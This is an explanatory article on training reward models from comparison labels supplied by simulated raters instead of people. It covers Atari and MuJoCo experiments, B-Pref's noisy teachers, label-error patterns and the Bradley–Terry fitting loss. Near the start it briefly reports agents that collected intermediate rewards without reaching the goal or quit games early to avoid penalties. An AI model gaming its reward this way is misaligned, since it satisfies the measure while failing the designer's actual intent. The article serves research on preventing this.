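# Learning reward models from simulated rather than human feedback

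## Learning a reward from comparisons, and why raters are simulated

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, which may be a video game or a simulated robot. At each step it receives an observation, such as the current screen image or the angles of the robot's joints, and chooses an action. Ordinarily it also receives a number at each step, called the reward. A learning algorithm gradually changes the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, to increase the total reward. An episode is one run of the task from start to end, such as a game of Pong or a robot's walk until it falls over. The environment resets after each episode.

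The reward is the designer's whole description of the task, so somebody has to write it as a formula, and for many tasks nobody knows how. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The formula would have to work from the robot's sensor readings, and a simple one that roughly fits the intention will often produce behaviour that earns a high reward but isn't what the designer wanted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that collected intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards.

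A person who cannot write the reward formula can often still tell good behaviour from bad when they see it. In learning from comparisons, a rater watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one, and a second program uses many such choices to work out a reward that would explain them. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons over numerical scores because they found that people compare clips much more consistently than they score them.

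A clip (many papers write "segment") is a recorded stretch of observations and actions, one to two seconds long in these experiments. The rater's answer is a preference label with one of three values: first clip better, second clip better, or equal. Raters can also click "can't tell", which removes the pair from the data. The raters were paid contractors, who were told to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only what they could see. For example, a clip in which the agent shoots an enemy ship is better than one in which an enemy ship shoots the agent. For the simulated robot called Hopper, they were to judge first by movement to the right and to break ties by the height of the robot's centre.

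The reward model is a neural network that takes in what happens at a single step and outputs a number, the predicted reward. No rater supplies this number. Training uses the raters' labels to adjust the network so that the predicted rewards, summed over a clip, tend to be higher for the clip the rater preferred. The agent can then learn from the predicted rewards at every step, including the vast majority that no rater sees. In the 2017 experiments, the labels covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

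### The loop, and the two places where researchers test it

Christiano and colleagues run three processes side by side:

1. The agent acts in the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates its policy to increase the sum of the rewards that the reward model predicts.
2. A program picks pairs of clips from the recordings of this behaviour and sends them to a rater for labelling.
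3. The reward model is refitted to the labels collected so far.

The first process sends clips to the second, the second sends labels to the third, and the third sends an updated reward model back to the first. No process waits for the others. Early in training the agent plays badly, so the labels can only distinguish one kind of bad play from another. As the agent improves, the clips show better play, and the labels cover distinctions that did not arise before. Labelling continues throughout training because a reward model trained only on the early clips would have no basis for scoring the later ones.

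Two test beds dominate this literature. One is a set of Atari video games from the Arcade Learning Environment, where the agent sees the screen and works the controls. Christiano and colleagues used seven of these games, including Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. The other is a set of simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics engine that computes how jointed bodies move under force. In some of their eight MuJoCo tasks, a legged robot must travel to the right. In others, the agent must balance a pendulum or bring the tip of an arm to a target.

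Both test beds have a built-in reward, called the true reward. In an Atari game it is the score, and in each robot task it is a short formula over distances, positions and velocities. The experimenters hide the true reward from the agent, even covering the score on the Atari screen with a black rectangle, and use it at the end to measure how well the agent has done.

The method is meant for tasks without a reward, but testing it on tasks that have one lets researchers measure how well it works. Christiano and colleagues also trained behaviours with no built-in reward, such as a Hopper that does backflips, but for those they could do little more than show videos and let readers judge.

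### Why simulate the rater

When a task has a built-in true reward, a program can read it and answer the comparisons. Christiano and colleagues did this alongside their human experiments. Whenever the agent's training called for a comparison, a "synthetic oracle" immediately chose the clip that had earned more true reward. A simulated rater is any program or model that gives the labels a person would otherwise give. An oracle is a simulated rater that reads the true reward and always prefers the clip with the higher total.

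The obvious reason to simulate raters is to save human time, though human labels are affordable for training a single agent. Contractors took three to five seconds on an average comparison and made several hundred to several thousand of them, so one training run took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours and would cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with roughly $25 for computing.

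But research requires training many agents. Two reinforcement learning runs with identical settings can end with quite different results, because the networks start from random values and the agent explores at random. In the 2017 paper, each curve for synthetic labels averages five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari, while each curve for human labels is a single run. The researchers also removed components of the method one at a time to see what each contributed, and they used synthetic labels for all of these tests.

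*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) compared three methods of learning from labels on nine games, with four label budgets from about 1,100 to 6,800 and three runs of each combination. That comes to about a million labels in total. At Christiano and colleagues' figure of a thousand labels an hour, a person would need more than a thousand hours to provide them. Ibarz and colleagues used the oracle for most of the labels and human annotators for one of the three methods, at the two largest budgets.

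One reason *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) gives for using a simulated rater is that, when only a few people take part in an evaluation, chance alone can lead researchers to a false conclusion about which algorithm is better. Human labelling also depends on people's availability. Christiano and colleagues attribute the uneven progress of their human-trained Hopper to one contractor who departed from the usual labelling schedule, and one author had to label two other robot tasks because time was short. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag had avoided these problems five years earlier in *APRIL* (2012) by simulating the expert. In one of their tasks, a simulated course of cancer treatment, a rule favoured whichever treatment ended with the smallest sum of tumour size and toxicity. They used the rule "for the sake of reproducibility", and could average their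 results over 101 runs.

The better argument for simulation, to my mind the one that would survive even if human labour were free, concerns measurement.

When the labels come from the true reward, an agent succeeds if it collects about as much of that reward as an agent trained on it directly. Researchers can't compute this when people supply the labels, because nobody has a formula for what people want. Labels from the true reward also make failures easier to trace. Ibarz and colleagues point out that when an agent trained with such labels plays badly, either the reward model has failed to fit the labels or the agent has failed to maximise the reward model's output. With human labels, the annotator may also have clicked the wrong clip or wanted something other than a high score.

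Simulated labels are older than the deep learning version of the method. In 2012 Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, built an automated expert around a target policy that they had designed by hand to perform nearly optimally. Given two clips that began from the same state, the expert tended to favour the one closer to what the target policy would have done, with some randomness. The researchers used the task's reward only to evaluate the result.

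Their learner inferred the target policy using the same probabilistic model that generated the expert's answers. This made the task easier than learning from a person, because the learner's assumptions about its rater were exactly right. Christiano and colleagues remark that it is unclear whether the approach can work with real human feedback.

### Three kinds of simulated rater

The exact oracle is the simplest simulated rater and the most common in the early experiments. It makes no errors from fatigue or from misreading a clip, and it can detect differences in true reward too small for any viewer to notice.

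Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) object that a rater that never errs is unrealistic, so *B-Pref*, their set of benchmark tasks for this kind of learning, includes oracles that make deliberate errors. These oracles still start from the true reward, but they may occasionally flip an answer or give extra weight to the end of a clip, as a forgetful viewer might. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) report in *PB²* that existing methods perform substantially worse when the rater makes mistakes on clips that resemble each other, which is where one would expect a person to make them too. Tests that use only an exact oracle would not reveal this problem.

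The remaining kind of simulated rater is a neural network. It is used mostly in work on language models, where the rater compares two written answers and there is no game score to use. Sometimes the network is itself a reward model fitted to human judgements, as in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026).

 

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) simulates the rater with a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large language model from Google, and trained on real human feedback. The rater scores both answers, converts the scores into a probability of choosing each one, and picks one at random according to those probabilities. The researchers deliberately made the models that learn from these choices much smaller than the rater, because human choices may also be more complex than the learning model can represent.

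In other work, a general-purpose language model is given a description of a person and judges in their place. *PRISM-X* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the demographic details of each participant in a human study and the participant's own account of their values, then had it rank the same kinds of conversation that the participant had ranked. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), people were once the only source of reliable preference data, but language models now supply some of it for training as well as for experiments.

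An oracle, whether exact or erring, requires the reward function that the method is supposed to do without. Christiano and colleagues trained the Hopper to do a backflip with 900 comparisons in less than an hour, and they gave the answers themselves because there was no formula for a backflip that an oracle could have used. If there had been one, they could have trained the agent on it directly and skipped the comparisons. An oracle can therefore test whether a method recovers a reward from labels, but it cannot replace people on a task whose reward nobody knows.

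Some researchers instead take the labels from an agent or policy that can already do the task, so they still need a solution before the learning starts. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) explores labels from an expert agent's value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given state. These labels help on tasks where rewards are so rare that a typical clip contains hardly any. The rater in the TAMER paper is an agent that had already learned to solve the task, and Wilson and colleagues used their hand-made policy.

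A neural judge can compare two essays without a formula for what makes an essay good. However, its judgements imitate human ones, and the only way to measure how well is to compare them with people's judgements.

Comparisons from human raters are less common than one might hope, even for games and robots. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024) surveyed the literature on learning from preferences, excluding work on language models, and recorded whether each paper had used human raters other than its own authors. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites this survey for the years 2012 to 2024 and reports that fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested with such raters.

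## How a simulated rater chooses a label

An exact oracle compares the clips' partial returns, which are the sums of true reward over their steps. If one Hopper clip earns 1.0, 1.2 and 0.9 over three steps and another earns 1.1, 0.4 and 1.3, the oracle compares 3.1 with 2.8 and picks the first. The label doesn't record the margin, so totals of 300 and 2 would have produced the same label. A reward at the start of a clip counts as much as one at the end.

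A simulated rater needs a rule for ties. In an Atari game with a sparse score, many seconds can pass without a point, so two clips often both total zero. The oracle of Christiano and colleagues labels such clips as equal. They report that ties never made up a large majority of their data, because they compared clips rather than single screens, and a clip is more likely to contain a point.

They add that a tie still carries a lot of information as long as ties are not too common. Suppose the reward model for Breakout has wrongly begun to predict a high reward whenever the ball is near the top of the screen. The oracle compares two clips that score nothing, one with the ball near the top and one without, and labels them equal. The next refitting pushes the two predicted sums closer together, which weakens the mistaken association. If nearly every pair tied, however, very few labels would help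 the reward model learn what scoring a point looks like.

Other simulators handle ties differently. Lee and colleagues' exact rule for B-Pref labels the second clip as preferred unless the first has a strictly larger total reward. In a game with sparse rewards, this would fill the data with meaningless preferences, but B-Pref uses only tasks with dense rewards, where exact ties are rare. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* drops a pair if the two returns differ by less than a tenth of their standard deviation.

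### SimTeacher, step by step

SimTeacher is B-Pref's procedure for imitating a fallible rater, and five settings control how far it departs from the exact oracle. Given two clips, the program goes through these steps:

1. If both totals fall below a threshold, δ_skip, it discards the pair. This imitates a person who sees nothing worth rewarding in either clip.
2. If the totals differ by less than a second threshold, δ_equal, it records the clips as equal.
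3. Otherwise it picks a clip at random, with odds that favour the better one. The rationality constant β and the discount γ set these odds.
4. With probability ε, it records the opposite of what it picked, as if the person had pressed the wrong key.

The odds in the third step come from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for turning two scores into a probability that one beats the other. For clips A and B, each H steps long, with true reward r at step t:

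$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{e^{\beta G_A}}{e^{\beta G_A} + e^{\beta G_B}}, \qquad G = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t$$

When γ is 1, G is the clip's total reward. If two clips have totals of 3 and 2 and β is 1, the program picks the better clip with probability e³/(e³ + e²), or about 0.73. With ε at 0.1, there is a 10% chance that the label is then swapped to the other clip. The better clip gets the label if the program picks it and no swap occurs (0.9 × 0.73), or if the program picks the worse clip and a swap occurs (0.1 × 0.27), for a total probability of about 0.68.

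When β is zero, the rater is equally likely to choose either clip, and as β grows without limit, the rater approaches the exact oracle. Only the gap between the clips' total rewards matters. When β is 1, a gap of 1 gives the better clip a 0.73 chance of being chosen, even if the totals are as high as 103 and 102. A gap of 5 raises that chance to more than 99%. The rater's random choices therefore cause errors mostly when the totals are close, whereas pressing the wrong key by accident is as likely on an obvious pair as on a hard one.

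β also multiplies the raw totals, and so its effect depends on the units of the reward. If a designer multiplied every reward in the task by ten, the gap of 1 would become a gap of 10 and the rater with β = 1 would almost never err. The same setting can describe a careless rater on one task and a nearly perfect one on another.

The discount γ gives more weight to later steps in a clip. The last step has a weight of 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on. Take two clips of three steps with rewards (3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2.6). An undiscounted rater prefers the first, by 3 to 2.6. With γ = 0.9, the first clip's score falls to 3 × 0.81 = 2.43, so the rater prefers the second. On a clip of 50 steps, the length B-Pref uses for its walking robots, the same γ gives the first step a weight of less than 0.01 and the last ten steps about two thirds of the total weight. The discount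 applies only in the third step of choosing a label, and the tests for skipping and for ties use undiscounted totals.

A fixed threshold would have the same problem with units as β, so Lee and colleagues set the threshold to a tenth of what the current policy earns on average over the length of a clip. For example, if the agent earns 400 in an episode of 1,000 steps, an average 50-step clip earns 20 and the threshold is 2. A rater using this threshold for ties would label clips that earn 21 and 19.5 as equal. Once the agent earns 800 per episode, the threshold is 4, so clips must differ by more for the rater to see a clear difference.

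The skipping step is the first thing to check when reusing the procedure on a task with negative rewards. In the version Lee and colleagues print, even a threshold of zero discards every pair in which both totals are negative.

### What B-Pref found

Lee and colleagues built six raters, which they call teachers, by changing the exact oracle in one respect at a time:

| Teacher | Change from the exact oracle |
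|---|---|
| Oracle | None |
| Stoc | Random choice with β = 1 |
| Mistake | Wrong key with probability ε = 0.1 |
| Skip | Discards pairs in which both clips earn too little |
| Equal | Records near-ties as equal |
| Myopic | Discount γ = 0.9 |

The experiments tested the teachers on four simulated tasks: a robot walking on two legs, a robot walking on four, a robot arm pressing a button, and a robot arm sweeping an object into a hole. The agents received joint and position readings but no images. The budget was at most 2,000 labels for the walking tasks and 20,000 for the arm tasks.

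The experiments compared two learning algorithms. PrefPPO reimplements Christiano and colleagues' method with a newer reinforcement learning algorithm, and PEBBLE is a later method that reuses the agent's old experience. Each combination had ten runs. For the walkers, the score was the agent's true return divided by the return of an agent trained directly on the true reward. For the arm, it was the success rate. Averaging only the middle half of the runs kept one lucky or failed run from deciding the result.

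PEBBLE did better than PrefPPO in most of the environments, with the largest gains on the arm tasks. Both algorithms learned fairly efficiently from the Oracle, Equal and Skip teachers, whose labels are never wrong, and both often did poorly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers. Softening the labels, so that the preferred clip counts for 0.95 and the other for 0.05, barely helped PEBBLE on the two-legged walker. The Mistake and Stoc teachers add different amounts of noise, because the Mistake teacher is designed to be wrong one time in ten, while the Stoc teacher's error rate depends on how close the two clips in each pair are.

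On the four-legged walker, the Equal and Skip teachers were more useful than the exact oracle, although they give less precise information or fewer labels. A plausible reason is that the oracle states an equally definite preference whether two clips are nearly identical in value or one shows walking and the other lying still, so the reward model learns to reproduce distinctions that do not matter for the task. When two clips are worth about the same, an equal label is more accurate.

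Another result on the same robot fits this interpretation. The Equal teacher labeled more pairs as ties when the program chose pairs on which the reward model was unsure than when it chose pairs at random, yet the agents ended with higher returns.

### Where the errors fall

Lee and colleagues grant that none of their teachers may match real human behaviour exactly. The Mistake teacher is perhaps the least lifelike, because it errs as often on a robot that walks beside one that lies on its back as on two nearly identical strides. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested errors that depend on what the clips contain. They began with the exact oracle's labels and flipped 10, 20, 30 or 40% of them, choosing which to flip according to one of several patterns:

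- In the similarity pattern, a flip is more likely when the two clips are close to each other. The program measures closeness either on the raw recordings or after a neural network has compressed them.
- In the magnitude pattern, flips depend on how much the forces at the robot's joints differ between the clips. Large, uneven forces make a movement look unstable, which might mislead a viewer.
- In the margin pattern, the program flips the pairs for which the current reward model predicts the closest totals.
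- Hybrid patterns combine the margin pattern with similarity or magnitude.

They also built an adversarial pattern to evade RIME, the learning algorithm in their main experiments. RIME filters or reverses labels that conflict strongly with the reward model's predictions. Its designers had tested it against uniform label flips.

At a 10% error rate, RIME's agents had lower returns under patterned errors than under uniform ones in 20 of 24 combinations of pattern and task. At higher rates the effect was less consistent. With 30% of labels wrong, the margin pattern cut the return of HalfCheetah, a running robot, from 473 to 182, but raised the two-legged walker's return from 363 to 498. Each figure is the average of five runs, which often differed by a hundred points or more, so many of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

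The evidence on mistakes between similar clips is mixed. Driss and colleagues found them especially harmful, but Li and colleagues found them often less harmful than uniform errors when the program measured similarity on the raw recordings. With 40% of labels wrong, agents on the walker task earned a return of 360 when the errors fell on similar clips and 120 when they were uniform. Li and colleagues suggest that a wrong label between similar clips does little damage because their rewards are usually similar. On the four-legged robot, however, similar-clip errors gave somewhat lower returns than uniform ones at every error rate.

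The margin pattern is an unrealistic model of a human rater because it depends on the reward model's current predictions, which no human rater can see. It works better as a stress test, since it puts errors where the reward model has the least evidence against them.

RIME often lost to algorithms that have no defence against wrong labels. On HalfCheetah, it did not come first in 94% of cases. A method that researchers tune against one simulated error can therefore look more robust than it is. Researchers need data about people to choose the right error to simulate.

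Data on human labeling errors are scarce in this work. Li and colleagues leave it to future user studies to measure how often non-experts make each kind of mistake. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* also leaves fitting the simulated noise to measurements of people to future work. Simulated and human errors may differ greatly. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that 60% and 55% of the human labels in two data sets for a simulated robot hand contradict the true reward. Random guessing would mislabel 50% of pairs with a clear winner, so raising ε cannot make B-Pref's Mistake teacher a plausible model of those raters.

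In work on language models, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* comes closer to using a simulator fitted to people. Its simulated rater applies the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1 to the scores of a reward model trained on human feedback. If that model was trained with the same formula, the gap between two answers' scores reflects how consistently people preferred one over the other, so the simulated rater's labels are closer to random where people disagreed.

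### Judging decisions instead of totals

All of these raters start from the reward inside the clip. This can produce a misleading label when an action's consequences come after the clip ends. Suppose a robot can either lunge forward, earning a reward of 1 but falling over, or steady itself, earning nothing now but 5 over the following steps. A rater that counts only the immediate reward favours the lunge.

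Dong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, simulate a rater that looks ahead. It compares two actions in the same state by their optimal advantage. To compute the advantage of an action, take the total reward the agent could expect if it took that action and behaved optimally ever after, and subtract what it could expect by behaving optimally from the start. The best action has an advantage of zero and every other action a negative one. The rater then applies the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1 to the two advantages:

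$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(A(a) - A(b))}}$$

In the robot's case, steadying has an advantage of 0 and the lunge has an advantage of 1 − 5 = −4, so the rater prefers steadying with probability 0.98. If the rater applied the same formula to the immediate rewards, which are 1 for the lunge and 0 for steadying, it would prefer the lunge with probability 0.73.

Dong and colleagues use these labels to train a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to learn new tasks "in context". The transformer receives a few labelled comparisons from each new task as part of its input and adjusts its behaviour without changing its parameters.

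One test bed is DarkRoom, a ten-by-ten grid with a hidden goal, where the only reward is a 1 for reaching the goal. Comparing the immediate rewards of two moves would nearly always give a tie. Comparing their advantages instead can distinguish a step towards the goal from a step away from it, provided that reaching the goal sooner is worth more than reaching it later.

In DarkRoom, a formula gives the exact optimal advantage. In the other test bed, a robot arm must reach a point in space, and the optimal policy is unknown. Dong and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary reinforcement learning agent on the true reward until it stopped improving, and used its estimates of future reward in place of the formula. At each step, the program drew one action from an early saved version of the agent, which earned 20% of the final return, and one from a later version, which earned 80%. It labelled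 the pair, then carried out the preferred action to reach the next state.

On the robot arm, a network trained only on these step-by-step labels did better than a comparison network that was given the true rewards and examples of optimal actions. In DarkRoom, the comparison network usually did better. Dong and colleagues also tested labels for whole trajectories, generated from total reward, and the results were less competitive. But a 150-step trajectory yields 150 step-by-step labels, while a pair of trajectories yields only one whole-trajectory label, so this result doesn't show that advantage is a better basis for labels than reward.

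As with other labels taken from an expert, whoever simulates this rater needs a solution to the task, or a good approximation of one.

The same idea extends from single actions to whole clips. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* defines an "optimality gap", a quantity close to regret, which measures how much worse the decisions in a clip are than the best possible ones:

$$\text{gap} = V(s_0) - \left(\sum_{i=0}^{H-1} \gamma^{i} r_i + \gamma^{H} V(s_H)\right)$$

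V(s) is the reward that an expert agent expects to collect from state s onwards. The gap is V at the start of the clip, minus the sum of the reward earned during the clip and V at its end. The discount in this formula gives more weight to early rewards, whereas B-Pref's gives more weight to later ones.

Suppose, without discounting, that two clips each earn a reward of 3 from a state where the expert's expected return is 10. The first ends with the robot walking steadily and 7 still to come, so its gap is 10 − 3 − 7 = 0. The second ends with the robot falling over and only 1 still to come, so its gap is 10 − 3 − 1 = 6. An exact oracle labels the clips as equal, but a rater that compares gaps prefers the first.

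On the simulated robots, the two raters agreed almost completely, except in states of catastrophic failure. A robot that is walking steadily can expect about as much future reward at the end of a clip as at the start, so the two V terms nearly cancel, leaving only the clip's own reward. Although the gap is useful where rewards are rare, the researchers generated the feedback for their main experiments from the true reward. Finding out whether people judge by something like regret requires human data.

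### Ratings, demonstrations and corrections

People can teach in other ways than by comparing. They can give a mark out of ten, show how a thing should be done, or fix a flawed attempt. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* simulates six forms of feedback from the same recordings:

- For a rating, the program divides the range of returns into ten bins of equal width and gives each clip a mark from 1 to 10.
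- For a comparison, it prefers the clip with the higher return.
- For a demonstration, it puts an expert agent in a saved state and records what the expert does.
- For a correction, it lets the expert replay a clip from the same starting state, and keeps the pair only if the expert earned more.
- For a description, it groups similar combinations of state and action into clusters and reports the average reward of each cluster.
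- For a descriptive preference, it compares two of these clusters.

Unlike a comparison, a rating preserves some of the margin between two clips. *ResponseRank* (2025) simulates another indicator of the margin, the rater's response time, which is shorter when the difference between the clips is clearer.

The study's ten environments were six MuJoCo robots, one robot arm and three driving tasks. For each environment, the researchers trained four expert agents and drew clips from twenty saved stages of their training, so the data included both clumsy and skilled behaviour. Each form of feedback had 10,000 clips of up to 50 steps, or 10,000 clusters. The researchers fitted a separate reward model to each form and trained agents on it, with five repetitions.

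Other forms of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments. Descriptive forms generally worked best, though demonstrations worked best on a swimming robot. With error-free feedback, some forms matched the expert in three environments. On the swimming robot and a four-legged robot called Ant, agents trained on learned rewards did much worse than those trained on the true reward.

The success of descriptions should be interpreted with some care because the simulator provides the average true reward for 10,000 small regions of the task, which is close to providing the reward function itself. A person would have to put a number on each of thousands of combinations of joint angles and forces. The researchers acknowledge that collecting such feedback from people is difficult. Different types of feedback require very different amounts of human work, even when the counts are equal.

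They also added random noise to the rewards or ratings before deriving the feedback. This flips comparisons mostly when two clips have similar returns, much as a finite β does. The noise moved reward models fitted to ratings and comparisons further from the true reward than those fitted to descriptions. For corrections, moderate noise sometimes improved the agent even though it made the reward model fit worse. The researchers suspect that the noise obscures near-ties, so the reward model learns mainly from clear differences. The improvement resembles the good results of B-Pref's Equal teacher.

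The correlation between a reward model's predictions and the true reward was a poor predictor of the agent's performance. On Ant, the correlation was high, but the agents still fell short of the expert's level. On Humanoid, a two-legged robot with arms, the correlations were lower, yet agents came near the expert's level, particularly with demonstrations. Averaging the reward models from all six forms of feedback matched the best single form on HalfCheetah, but on a two-legged walker it did no better than the average of the single forms.

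## Fitting the reward model while the agent trains

Christiano and colleagues fit the reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula. SimTeacher puts true rewards into it to get the odds of a label. Here a program puts in the network's predicted rewards and adjusts the network until the odds agree with the labels:

$$\hat P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{e^{\hat R_A}}{e^{\hat R_A} + e^{\hat R_B}}, \qquad \hat R = \sum_t \hat r_t$$

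Here r̂ is the network's output at one step, and R̂ is the sum of these outputs over the clip. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other.

The training program measures the disagreement between odds and labels with the cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \left[\mu_A \ln \hat P(\text{A preferred}) + \mu_B \ln \hat P(\text{B preferred})\right]$$

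If the rater preferred A, μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0. If the rater preferred B, μ_A is 0 and μ_B is 1. If the rater labeled them equal, both are ½.

### One update

Suppose the network predicts totals of 1.2 for clip A and 0.7 for clip B, and the rater preferred A. The formula gives A a probability of e^1.2/(e^1.2 + e^0.7), or 0.62. Christiano and colleagues assume that the rater answers at random 10% of the time, which changes the probability to 0.9 × 0.62 + 0.05 = 0.61. The loss for this pair is −ln 0.61 = 0.49.

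The update changes the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If the totals moved to 1.3 and 0.6, the probability would rise to 0.65 and the loss would fall to 0.43. If the rater had preferred B, the original loss would have been 0.94 and the update would have moved the totals in the opposite direction.

Because R̂ is a plain sum, the update pushes the predicted reward up by the same amount at every step of clip A and down by the same amount at every step of clip B. One label is therefore not enough to tell which moment made A better. But the network gives the same output for the same input, and over thousands of pairs, the screens on which a brick breaks appear mostly in preferred clips. Their predicted rewards rise, while the pushes on uninformative screens roughly cancel.

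The 10% allowance for human error stays in place even when the labels come from an oracle that makes no mistakes. This does little harm, since the predicted probability can't exceed 0.95 and the most obvious pair therefore still has a loss of 0.05. The allowance is more useful when the rater can make mistakes. If the predicted totals are 10 apart and the label wrongly marks the lower one as better, the allowance reduces the loss from about 10 to 3, and the mistaken label barely changes the network.

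Softened labels barely helped PEBBLE in B-Pref, but that result is not much of a test of the 2017 allowance. Lee and colleagues present the two as the same adjustment, but softening changes the label and leaves the prediction alone. In the example, a softened label would still give a loss of 9.5 and push nearly as hard as an ordinary one.

Even without the allowance, the formula describes an exact oracle poorly, because it gives two clips nearly equal chances of being preferred when their totals are close. Ibarz and colleagues saw this problem in Enduro, a racing game that awards points continuously according to speed. Two clips that look alike can differ by a point, and the oracle will always prefer the higher-scoring one.

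To judge the fit in each game, they compared the loss with its lowest possible value. The loss on a tie is at least ln 2, or 0.69, which it reaches when the two predicted totals match. If 40% of the labels are ties, the average loss can't fall below 0.28. The loss came fairly close to this minimum in BeamRider, Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, and was 50 to 100% above it in Hero, Qbert and Seaquest. In Enduro it was more than four times the minimum. Despite this poor fit, the Enduro agent played well, because the reward model had learned the events that matter, such as crashes, and its predictions followed the score closely.

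### The network and what it may see

The Atari reward network takes four consecutive screens, each shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels, because a single screen cannot show which way a ball is moving. The screens pass through four convolutional layers, which slide small filters over an image to detect local patterns. Each layer has sixteen filters, measuring 7 × 7, 5 × 5, 3 × 3 and 3 × 3 in successive layers. A layer of 64 units then combines the results, and the network outputs one number. Ibarz and colleagues also tried giving the network the agent's action, but this did not improve performance.

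For the simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues used a much smaller network, with two layers of 64 units. The true rewards in those tasks are at most quadratic in the observations, so a simpler model would have been enough. But they wanted a model that could also learn rewards nobody had written down, such as the reward for a backflip.

The experimenters black out the score because, if the score were visible, the reward model might simply learn to read it. They also cover the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro. Ibarz and colleagues noticed by accident that the agent's own network is sensitive to this masking. In games where the agent depends on recorded human play, its score fell to zero when the black area in the recordings was slightly misaligned with the one on the agent's screens.

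With only a few thousand labels, a network can memorise the training pairs without learning anything that carries over to new clips. To detect this, the program holds back 1/e of the labels, about 37%, and checks the loss on them. It also penalises large weights, adjusting the penalty to keep the loss on the held-back labels between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, also discourages memorising. Ibarz and colleagues added noise to the pixels and a penalty on large predicted rewards. They also tried reusing image layers from a network trained on photographs, which helped only slightly, and sharing layers between the policy and the reward model, which made training unstable.

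### Scale and timing

Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but can disrupt a learning algorithm whose settings suit rewards of a certain size. The program therefore rescales the reward model's output before passing it to the agent. Christiano and colleagues used a standard deviation of 1 on the robot tasks and 0.05 on Atari, so that on Atari they could keep the settings they used for the game's own score. Ibarz and colleagues also settled on 0.05 by experiment, and recomputed the scaling every 100,000 agent steps. The program also sets the average reward to zero, since the loss cannot determine a constant added to the reward at every step.

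The labels come quickly at first and then more and more slowly. In Ibarz and colleagues' full Atari schedule, the first 500 labels come before the main training loop. After T further steps, the labelling rate is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000}{T + 5{,}000{,}000}$$

The rate falls to half its initial value after 5 million steps and to a tenth after 45 million. Of the 6,300 labels in a run of 50 million steps, the formula puts about 1,800 in the first tenth of the run and 250 in the last tenth.

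This schedule is a compromise between giving the agent a usable reward from the start, without which it may settle into a bad policy and never recover, and continuing to collect labels as it improves. Collecting labels only at the start gave poor results. On Atari, Christiano and colleagues also kept only the latest 3,000 labels, so that old labels would not accumulate and far outnumber new ones.

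The exact labelling schedule may not matter much. Lee and colleagues ran PEBBLE with labels from an exact oracle, supplied at falling, constant or rising rates. With the total number of labels held the same, they found no big difference in most environments.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Christiano and colleagues train an ensemble of three reward models at once. Each model learns from its own random sample of the labels, drawn with replacement, so some labels appear more than once and others not at all. The agent's reward is the average of the three models' rescaled outputs.

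The program also uses the ensemble to choose which pairs to send the rater. It draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, has each model predict the probability that the first clip wins, and sends the pairs on which the predictions vary most. If the models give one pair probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another pair 0.6 three times, the program picks the first pair. Three models trained on much the same labels should disagree only where those labels give little information about which clip is better.

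To test this selection method, the researchers replaced it with random choice, using 700 oracle labels on the robot tasks and 5,500 on Atari. Choosing by disagreement made performance worse on some tasks. Another test removed the ensemble, which also forced random selection because a single model gives no disagreement to measure. The fair comparison for that test is therefore an ensemble with random selection, not the full method.

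A year later, Ibarz and colleagues dropped both the ensemble and the selection step. In their experiments, selecting by disagreement worked no better than choosing at random, and it slowed down updates to the reward model.

B-Pref has a more favourable result. On the four-legged walker, PEBBLE learned best when the program chose pairs by uncertainty, whether it measured uncertainty as disagreement among an ensemble of models or as the entropy of one model's prediction. These two measures can conflict. If three models all give a pair a probability of 0.5, the entropy is at its maximum but the disagreement is zero. Choosing pairs to cover as many different situations as possible did no better than random choice and took longer.

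That comparison covers a single robot and the Atari evidence is mixed, so clever selection may not be worth using on a new task. Researchers still use it. *PRIMT* (2025), whose feedback comes from foundation models, picks the pairs with the greatest variance across an ensemble, much as Christiano and colleagues did.

### Clips, single frames and true totals

In a further test, limited to the robot tasks, the oracle compared single frames instead of 1.5-second clips. With the same number of labels the agents did much worse, and Christiano and colleagues judged that matching the original results would take significantly more comparisons. This is unsurprising, because a clip lasts 15 to 60 steps, depending on the robot, so 700 comparisons of clips cover between 21,000 and 84,000 steps of behaviour, while 700 comparisons of single frames cover only 1,400.

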